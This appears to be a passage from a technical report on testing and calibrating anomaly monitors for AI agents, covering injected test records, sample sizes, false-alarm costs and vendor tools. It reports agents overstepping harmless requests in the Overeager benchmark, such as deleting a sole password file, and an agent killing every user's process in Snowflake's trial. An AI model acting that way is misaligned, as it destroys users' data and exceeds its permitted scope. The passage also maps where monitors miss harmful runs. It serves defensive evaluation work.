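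Altering the record also tests only the statistics. If the monitor doesn't record file edits made by scripts, typing "50 files" into the record will trigger an alert, but a real script that edits 50 files will not. For at least a few cases in each stratum, the agent or a script should therefore produce the effect in a test copy of the system.

### Moving a record to another task

The third injection changes the task but not the effects. The operator takes the whole effect record of a refactoring and attaches it to a request to pay a supplier. The recorded effects all happened and are consistent with each other. The only fault is that the record doesn't match the request, so this injection tests the conditioning itself.

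A pooled baseline gives a refactoring record the same score after it is moved among the payments, so it flags moved refactorings exactly as often as ordinary ones. At the invented company, it flags 5% of the moved refactorings and misses the rest. The task-conditioned baseline should flag almost all of them, because nearly every refactoring changes a file and payments normally change none.

The operator should attach the record to the text of the payment request, not to the label "payment". Otherwise the test skips the classifier and won't show that the monitor would fail on a payment request misclassified as a refactoring.

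Results should be reported separately for each pair of tasks and each direction, because it matters which task a record is moved from and which it is moved to. For example, if the record of a support reply is paired with a payment request, it shows no edits and no transfer. The record then describes a payment that didn't happen, and a monitor with only upper limits won't flag it, whether or not it should.

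*SDOoop* (2024) contains a similar test for data with a daily or weekly rhythm. The test adds points with ordinary values at the wrong times. As the share of these points rises, the ranking accuracy of traditional detectors falls sharply, while the paper's own time-aware method stays the most accurate throughout. The size of this advantage means little, because the data are synthetic and have the kind of rhythm the method was built to model. The failure of the traditional detectors, however, follows from the design of the test.

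### How Song and colleagues made their anomalies

Moving records is an old technique that Song and colleagues used to create anomalies in datasets that had none. Li and van Leeuwen call the method a de facto standard. As *Robust Contextual Outlier Detection* describes it, the software picks a record at random and draws 50 others, or a quarter of the dataset if that is fewer. It finds the one whose behaviour differs most from the first record's, then copies that behaviour to the first record, whose context stays the same.

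Taking the most different of 50 candidates is meant to prevent a common failure, in which the new behaviour is also normal in its new context. For example, the record of a small refactoring would look normal for a bug fix. But the most different record is often extreme, which creates another problem. *Unsupervised Graph Outlier Detection* (2022) examines this problem in networks of connected items, each described by a list of numbers. Choosing the most distant candidate affects the overall magnitude of these numbers, so the study tests how well magnitude alone identifies the injected items.

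The invented company would have the same problem. Suppose the operator starts from a payment and picks, from 50 random runs, the record with the most changed files. The pooled limit flags 1% of all runs, so the chance that the largest of 50 exceeds it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. For a single random record, the chance is 1%. The pooled monitor would therefore seem to detect about 40% of misplaced records without using the task. It is better to move records at random, discard those that a reviewer considers acceptable for the new task, and check that a detector that uses only the total size does no better than chance.

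Song and colleagues compared three versions of their method with standard detectors on more than 13 datasets, and recommended the version that Li and van Leeuwen later compared with QCAD. The later comparison used additive injections, and most standard detectors did poorly on most of its ten synthetic datasets. Song and colleagues' method slightly beat QCAD on one of the ten by the precision-recall measure. Li and van Leeuwen reduced the method's number of bell curves from 30 to five because their experiments would otherwise have taken more than a month. This change may have put the method at a disadvantage.

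*Robust Contextual Outlier Detection* reports a weakness in the method. In a small invented example of card purchases, the method gave its lowest scores to three suspicious purchases because the buyers had unusual incomes and there were few similar customers to compare them with. It also gave high scores to two purchases that fitted the general relation between income and spending. The example comes from the inventors of a competing method and has only a handful of notable points, but it shows what random injection can overlook. Most randomly chosen records come from common contexts, so a monitor could fail in every rare context and still get a good result.

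### How many injections does each stratum need?

Suppose the company alters 30 payment runs and the monitor flags all 30. The calculation used earlier for rare irreversible acts, (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, gives a 95% upper bound of about 9.5% on the miss rate. A monitor that misses 9.5% of harmful payments would have about a 5% chance of flagging all 30. AgentGuardian's test was smaller, with ten misleading requests for each application.

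| Altered runs | Upper bound if the monitor misses none | 95% interval if it misses a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2% to 27% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5% to 18% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 7% to 14% |

The bound covers only one task type. To be 95% confident about all 20 at once, with no misses in 30 for any of them, the company would have to accept a bound of about 18% for each.

Three hundred altered runs made from 20 copies of each of 15 payments contain far less information than runs from 300 different payments. As with calibration, the operator should count the original jobs. The results also depend on which records were altered, so Li and van Leeuwen repeat the whole injection ten times on each dataset and report the spread. An operator could do the same and recalibrate each time on a different sample, because the limit also varies by chance.

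Each stratum needs its own result because an average can hide a complete failure. Here the company has spread 1,000 altered runs over its task types in proportion to traffic and tested two monitors on them:

| Task type | Altered runs | Missed by monitor A | Missed by monitor B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support reply | 700 | 7 (1%) | 105 (15%) |
| Refactoring | 200 | 10 (5%) | 30 (15%) |
| Supplier payment | 100 | 100 (100%) | 15 (15%) |
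| All | 1,000 | 117 (11.7%) | 150 (15%) |

Monitor A has the better average miss rate but is useless for payments, perhaps because nobody connected it to the bank's records. Using an equal number of injections in each stratum would make this failure more visible by raising A's average to 35%. An operator would still have to read each stratum's results separately, since missing a payment and missing a support reply may cause very different amounts of harm.

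### What should the baseline be compared with?

A low miss rate alone doesn't show that the conditions helped. The operator also needs to run other monitors on the same altered runs, with the same total number of false alarms, and compare their miss rates.

The obvious test is to compare the conditioned baseline with a pooled one that uses the same effects, the same kind of model and the same amount of data. The standard detectors in Li and van Leeuwen's study don't provide this comparison, because they received the context as extra columns.

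Shuffling the task labels is a stricter check. The operator keeps every effect record, randomly reassigns the labels among the runs, and fits and calibrates everything again. The monitor still has 20 groups of the same sizes, but the groups no longer correspond to tasks. If it performs as well as before, the improvement over pooling came from something other than the task labels, such as a more flexible model. At the invented company, each shuffled group would contain the same mixture of tasks, so its limit would be near the pooled limit of 190 files and it would miss about 95% of the moved refactorings. Shuffling only among runs by the same user and in the same environment shows how much the task adds to those two conditions. A single shuffle can perform well by chance, so it's worth doing at least 20.

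The third method to compare with the baseline is a language model judge that is given the request and the effects but no information about past runs. It could make the baseline unnecessary. In the Agent-Sentry tests, such a judge did almost as well alone as the full system. A judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold for adjusting its false alarm rate, so the operator should either ask it for a numerical score or set the baseline to the same false alarm rate before comparing the two.

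All the monitors are tested on the same cases, so a comparison between two of them depends only on the cases where they disagree. If the conditioned baseline catches 12 altered payments that the judge misses, and the judge catches two that the baseline misses, equally good monitors would produce a split at least that uneven about 1.3% of the time, regardless of how many altered payments both catch.

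### Unprompted excess in the Overeager benchmark

The realism of an injected effect depends on the person who invents it, and an agent that does too much of its own accord may produce subtler effects. The Overeager benchmark, which Qu and colleagues published in May 2026, provides such cases. In each of its 500 scenarios, a user asks for something harmless and the agent has an opportunity to go too far. The researchers collected about 7,500 runs from four coding agents with six language models.

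In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder. The folder contains two project files, two pieces of rubbish and an old file with the only copy of a database password. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Three of the four agents deleted the password file.

Each scenario has rules, written in advance, that identify the forbidden actions. Software applies these rules to the logs and the before-and-after snapshots. To check that a scenario can distinguish careful agents from careless ones, Qu and colleagues specify a cautious, a moderate and an overeager script. The cautious script must break fewer rules than the overeager one. This check is sensible for any injected case, but here it eliminated none of the 505 candidate scenarios; the only five rejected were duplicates.

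In Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, which let agents act fairly freely, agents overstepped their task in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. In OpenHands, which asks before continuing, they did so in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs.

These averages also combine rates that differ by type of task and kind of excess. In one repetition of the benchmark, the overall rate was 12.4% for Claude Code and 2.3% for OpenHands, but for cleaning tasks the rates were 8% and 20%, respectively. There were only 25 cleaning scenarios, so the reversal may be due to chance. Claude Code's rates for the 24 kinds of excess ranged from 0% to 73%.

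The 73% figure for scenarios about acting on something that may have changed since the agent checked it is probably too high. When two people independently labelled 50 runs, the rules had caught every run that the people considered excessive, but six of the 25 runs the rules flagged were false positives, and these were concentrated in this kind of scenario.

The wording of the test also changed what the agents did. Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code twice, once with a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do and once without it:

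| Model in Claude Code | Scope stated | Scope removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The 0.0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.8%. The size of the increase is also uncertain. The 76 scenarios were selected by hand, and repeating the test with MiniMax and no stated scope gave 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In the full benchmark, where the style of the request, the number of files and other details also varied, stating the scope lowered GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. Still, a company that tests with carefully written requests could see almost no excess and then deploy the agent to employees who write "tidy this up", so it is safest to test with requests that employees have actually written.

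An operator could test a baseline on this benchmark by fitting it to runs that broke no rule and counting how many of the other runs it flags, with different scenarios for fitting and testing. Qu and colleagues plan to release the logs. The tidying example suggests a baseline of counts would do badly. A correct run deletes two files and a harmful one may delete three, which is unremarkable for a cleaning task, so the monitor would have to record which files the agent deleted.

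The scenarios also can't test much conditioning, because all of them involve coding agents in small prepared folders and none of the 24 kinds of excess has more than 30 scenarios. When one scenario is run with 15 combinations of agent and model, all the runs share the same files and the same trap. Qu and colleagues treat runs as independent when they calculate their intervals, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

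### How far could ATBench-Codex serve?

ATBench-Codex, one of the two benchmarks from Yang and colleagues, covers a wider range of dangers in coding work. Each record contains the user's task, the available tools, the agent's actions and their results, and a label of safe or unsafe. Many also show whether an action needed approval. A baseline could use as strata the groups that the paper suggests reporting separately: destructive changes, unsafe shell commands and external transfers; runs with and without network access; and short bug fixes and long tasks.

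The benchmark is most useful for testing the language-model judge. The published scores fit a test set of 250 safe and 250 unsafe runs, from which the false alarm rates follow:

| Judge | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.2% | 89.6% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 78.8% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 39.2% | 2.8% |
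| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 34.0% | 4.8% |

The judge that catches the largest share of unsafe runs flags nearly every run, so that share alone is a poor way to rank the judges. None of them comes close to a 1% false alarm rate, although stronger models may do better. AgentDoG has the highest accuracy, but this may be partly because it comes from the same project as the benchmark and uses the same classification of risks.

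ATBench-Codex can't supply the baseline. Software generated its runs to cover a list of risks, so the number of files a typical bug fix changes in them reflects the generator's choices. Half of the runs are unsafe, and there is no history of particular users or companies to condition on. But an operator could add the harmful actions from the unsafe runs to its own legitimate runs as foreign effects, which would give it a more varied set of harmful actions than its staff might think of.

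An operator would learn more about unprompted excess by replaying its own employees' requests in a copy of its systems, with a few traps added, such as an old password file in a folder that needs tidying. Reviewers who haven't seen the monitor's scores would have to decide which runs went too far. The copy also has to be convincing, because an agent that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it does in real use.

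## What do alerts cost in a real deployment?

Harmful runs usually make up a far larger share of tests than of real work. Half the test runs in ATBench-Codex are unsafe, so about three in four alerts from the judge AgentDoG are correct, even though it flags 27.6% of safe runs. If only 5 of the invented company's 10,000 monthly runs were harmful, AgentDoG would catch four or five of them and raise about 2,760 false alarms.

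Suppose the company has a much better monitor, which catches 80% of harmful runs and has a 1% false alarm rate. It would raise 4 true alerts and 100 false ones a month, so about one alert in 26 would be correct. In general, if p is the share of runs that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

P(harmful | alert) = p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f)

Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only one true alert a month, and 95% of alerts would still be false. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave 4 true alerts and 10 false ones. For half of all alerts to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.04%. The rank formula requires 2,499 past runs in each stratum to reach that rate, or five months of data for a task type with 500 runs a month.

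Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that looks for intruders in computer systems, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. In the later journal version, he added that the required rate may in some cases be too low to achieve.

The staff time needed depends on how long each alert takes to resolve. Google says that analysing a security alert manually typically takes 30 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. At that rate, 104 alerts take 52 hours, or 13 hours for each harmful run found. Google was promoting a tool that shortens the analysis to a minute, so it had no reason to understate the time. But in the survey by Abnormal AI, just over half of respondents said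 their organisations needed at least four hours to investigate and fix a behavioural anomaly, as Help Net Security reports. That period runs from detection to completion, so it includes time when nobody is working on the anomaly.

Acting on every alert is expensive, but ignoring alerts makes the monitor useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times to address this problem. Another option is to act only when a second check agrees with the monitor. If the second check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the monitor's, this leaves about 3.2 true alerts and one false alarm a month, but the company misses 36% of harmful runs instead of 20%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a strange but legitimate request may trigger a false alarm from both.

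### Dividing reviews by possible harm

With a 1% threshold in every stratum, most of the company's 100 monthly reviews go to support replies. The table compares this with a division that gives more of the reviews to payments. The assumptions are that the monitor catches 70% of harmful runs at a 0.5% false alarm rate, 80% at 1% and 92% at 4.5%, and that a review prevents the whole loss. For simplicity, only false alarms count against the budget.

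| Task type | Harmful runs a month | Loss if missed | Alerts at 1% each | Expected loss | Alerts divided by harm | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support reply | 3 | $1,000 | 70 | $600 | 35 | $900 |
| Refactoring | 1 | $10,000 | 20 | $2,000 | 20 | $2,000 |
| Supplier payment | 1 | $50,000 | 10 | $10,000 | 45 | $4,000 |
| All | 5 | | 100 | $12,600 | 100 | $6,900 |

The second division catches slightly fewer harmful runs, 3.8 a month instead of 4, but almost halves the expected loss. Moving alerts to another stratum is worthwhile as long as the next few would prevent more loss there than where they are now. The estimates of harm can be rough. Moving 35 alerts from support replies to payments saves $6,000 and costs $300, so the estimated ratio between the two could be too high by a factor of almost 20 and the move would still be worthwhile.

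The detection rates matter more, and 92% may be too optimistic for payments. A payment run that edits files already triggers an alert, so the extra alerts would have to come from effects that vary, such as the amount. Raising the false alarm rate from 1% to 4.5% lowers the limit on amounts from $60,000 to about $24,000. The monitor would then miss 55% of payments that are ten times too large because of an error, down from 77%. Checking each amount against its purchase order would probably help more than doing 35 extra reviews.

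Only harm that a review can still prevent should count in favour of an alert. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes an assessment of 100 commercial and publicly available agents, in which 38% completed irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly raise an alert. Another 37% had good logs but weak defences, so the logs would mainly help investigators afterwards. This is another reason to require approval before irreversible actions.

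### Snowflake's trial

Few companies have published figures from real use. Snowflake, a cloud data company, has published some for its Dangerous Agent Activity Detection (DAAD), a product it plans to sell. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked them.

DAAD reads trajectories, which are records of the steps an agent took. A small, cheap model screens all of them and passes suspicious ones to a stronger reasoning model, which also receives context such as the user's role and authority. DAAD is therefore a model-based judge with context rather than a statistical baseline.

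In a three-week trial, Snowflake ran DAAD on about 6,000 sessions by staff who attack the company's systems to test their security. The first stage flagged potentially risky activity by every one of these users, but the second stage, which used the authorised scope of their tests, raised no alerts. Much of what a security tester does would look alarming in anyone else's session, so this is an extreme case of normal behaviour depending on the task. However, the second stage had both a stronger model and more context, and Snowflake doesn't report how each would have performed alone. Snowflake also doesn't report a detection rate for the trial, and a system that dismissed everything a tester did would have produced the same result.

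The other trial covered about 12,000 trajectories from engineers. DAAD flagged three users. One alert was correct, as an agent had terminated a process for every user of a shared cloud workspace. The other two users were doing ordinary software development that resembled network scanning. One correct alert in three is far better than one in 26, but a sample of three is compatible with a true rate of correct alerts anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

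Snowflake also had three reasoning models review every trajectory, including those DAAD had passed, and had people review the ones on which the models disagreed. This is a sensible way to look for harmful runs that DAAD missed, but a run that all three models also missed would not have reached a person.

DAAD now processes about 18,000 of Snowflake's internal trajectories a day and flags less than 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36. At 30 minutes each, 36 alerts would take 18 hours, which is more than two people's working day. The actual number of alerts may be much lower. If flags were as rare as in the engineers' trial, with one trajectory for each flagged user, there would be four or five a day. Snowflake doesn't say how many of the production flags were correct.

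### What AWS and Google document

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends something closer to a statistical baseline. Its *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises operators to collect two to four weeks of data on each agent before looking for anomalies. The data include how often the agent chooses each tool and how often it hands a case to a person. So that operators don't miss serious alerts among minor ones, AWS recommends investigating performance problems automatically, having people review odd behaviour, and escalating security problems immediately.

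In two weeks, the invented company would collect about 230 runs of an average task type, which is enough for a 1% threshold but fewer than the 300 suggested earlier. Four weeks would give about 470. A tax export that customers request ten times a month would run only about five times in two weeks and nine times in four. Two weeks may also miss the end of the month, when a finance department makes many of its payments.

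AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns that generic thresholds cause false alarms or miss anomalies, and recommends different measurements for different agents. A support agent might be measured by how many emails it sends and how many records it retrieves across customers, and a coding agent by its code commits and commands. The baseline then depends on the agent, which is enough if each agent has a single job. But the invented company's agent handles support, code and payments, and neither document describes separate baselines for one agent's tasks.

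AWS's suggested tool, CloudWatch, also monitors a measurement over time instead of judging each run. *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection* explains that CloudWatch learns a band of expected values from up to two weeks of data, allowing for hourly, daily and weekly patterns. Suppose the company tracks the total number of files changed per hour. The average is about 156 and, if refactorings arrive at random around the clock, the standard deviation is about 170. A payment run that edits 50 files would not stand out in that total. CloudWatch accepts custom measurements, so the company could track "files changed in payment runs" separately. That would condition the baseline on the task, but the company would have to supply the task labels itself.

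AWS also recommends responding to severe anomalies automatically by saving the agent's state, revoking its credentials and warning the systems that depend on it. This can limit damage within minutes, but a false alarm stops legitimate work. AWS also advises requiring more than one person to restore the agent. At a 1% false alarm rate, the company would shut down its agent more than three times a day, so automatic shutdown needs a much stricter threshold than human review.

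Google announced Agent Anomaly Detection in April 2026. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes lightweight statistical and machine-learning models that select unusual sessions for closer analysis, which gives a verdict and a plain-language explanation. The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down but also can't hold an action for approval.

One of Google's threat categories covers agents that abandon their declared role or depart from their instructions. The service also needs access to prompts and responses, so the closer analysis could take the user's request into account. Google doesn't explain what the first layer compares a session with. Its technical reference, *Agent Platform API . projects . locations . monitoredAgents . analyzedSessions*, lists session fields for the agent, the user and the severity of any findings, but none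 for the type of task. If the first layer ignores the task, the closer analysis will never receive a run that is unusual only for its task.

The same reference shows that an operator can sort sessions by severity, but the default order is newest first. A team with time for only some of the alerts should sort by severity instead. None of these AWS and Google documents gives a false alarm rate or a miss rate.

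### How many security teams can define normal behaviour?

Abnormal AI's 2026 survey suggests that many organisations don't yet have a usable baseline for agents. The survey covered 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew. In its press release, Abnormal AI says 46% described themselves as not at all effective at establishing what normal agent behaviour looks like. IT Brew reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining it, but that figure may come from a different survey question.

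About two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective, so few chose an answer in the middle. One possible reason is that about half of organisations keep no baseline for agents. Respondents were judging their own work, and Abnormal AI sells behavioural monitoring, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Still, respondents named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as the main obstacles to wider use of baselines, which fits the arithmetic of base rates.

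Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that many companies lack a good inventory of their agents. She recommends giving each agent an owner who defines what is normal for it. Someone also has to keep that definition up to date.

### When the agent changes

A new model, tool or permission can suddenly change what legitimate runs do. Suppose the company gives its agent a refund tool, and 2% of support replies then include a refund. The old baseline contains no money transfers in support replies, so the monitor raises 140 false alarms in the first month, more than the total number of alerts the company can review in that time.

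Each baseline therefore needs a version number, linked to the model, system prompt, tools and permissions in use when the company collected the data. The record should also include the dates of the data, the limits and who approved them. A reviewer can then find out why the monitor flagged a run three months ago, and the company can restore the old baseline if it goes back to the old model.

A trial period gives a new version some history before everyone uses it. If the company randomly assigned a tenth of its refactorings to a new model, it would have 99 runs in about two weeks and 300 in six weeks. It could apply the old limits during the trial while recording which runs the proposed new limits would flag. Before approving the new baseline, reviewers would then see which runs it would no longer flag. For a new tool, an expected-effect envelope can supply the first estimates.

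The company also needs rules about which runs may update a baseline. CloudWatch lets users exclude periods such as deployments from the training data, and an operator should also exclude tests and known incidents. Flagged runs need more care because adding them all could let harmful runs raise the limits, as with any contaminated history, but leaving them all out causes a problem that builds up over time.

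Suppose the company recalculates the 99th percentile for refactorings every month and leaves out all flagged runs. The first update removes the top 1% of legitimate runs and sets the new limit at the 99th percentile of the rest, which is only the 98th percentile of all legitimate runs. Each later update lowers the limit further. After 12 updates, it has fallen from 400 files to about 110, and the false alarm rate has risen from 1% to 12%, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. This is another reason for reviewers to put legitimate flagged runs back into the data.

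### Frozen or continuously updated?

A frozen baseline keeps the same limits until someone replaces it, while a continuously updated one adjusts them using recent runs. The table shows how many refactorings each would flag in a month if every run were legitimate. The updated baseline recalculates its limit at the end of each month, including the legitimate runs it flagged in the calculation.

| Change in the number of files edited | Frozen limit of 400 files | Limit updated monthly |
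| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 20 |
| A new model doubles it | 88 every month | 88 in the first month, then 20 |
| A new model halves it | 3 every month | 3 in the first month, then 20 |
| It grows by 10% a month | 194 after a year | about 25 every month |

When the number halves, the frozen limit becomes too high and misses runs it should flag. The correct limit would now be 200 files, but a run that edits 300 still passes, and the drop in alerts looks like an improvement.

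AWS favours updating the baseline, because one frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It suggests weekly updates for agents that are still changing and monthly or slower updates for stable agents. But AWS also wants anomaly detection to reveal gradual shifts, such as a slow rise in the share of cases that the agent hands to people, and a baseline that learns from recent data tends to treat these shifts as normal. In the last row of the table, the agent edits about three times as many files after a year, but the updated limit produces only five extra alerts a month.

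The company can use an updated limit for alerts and keep a frozen baseline from a reviewed period for comparison. Each month it would compare the two for every task type, which takes far less work than reviewing the alerts a frozen limit would raise. If the updated limit had risen more than a quarter above the frozen baseline, the agent's owner would have to find out why before approving any further increase. With growth of 10% a month, that would happen at the third update. For task types with few runs, the company should also compare medians, because a 99th percentile can easily move that far by chance.
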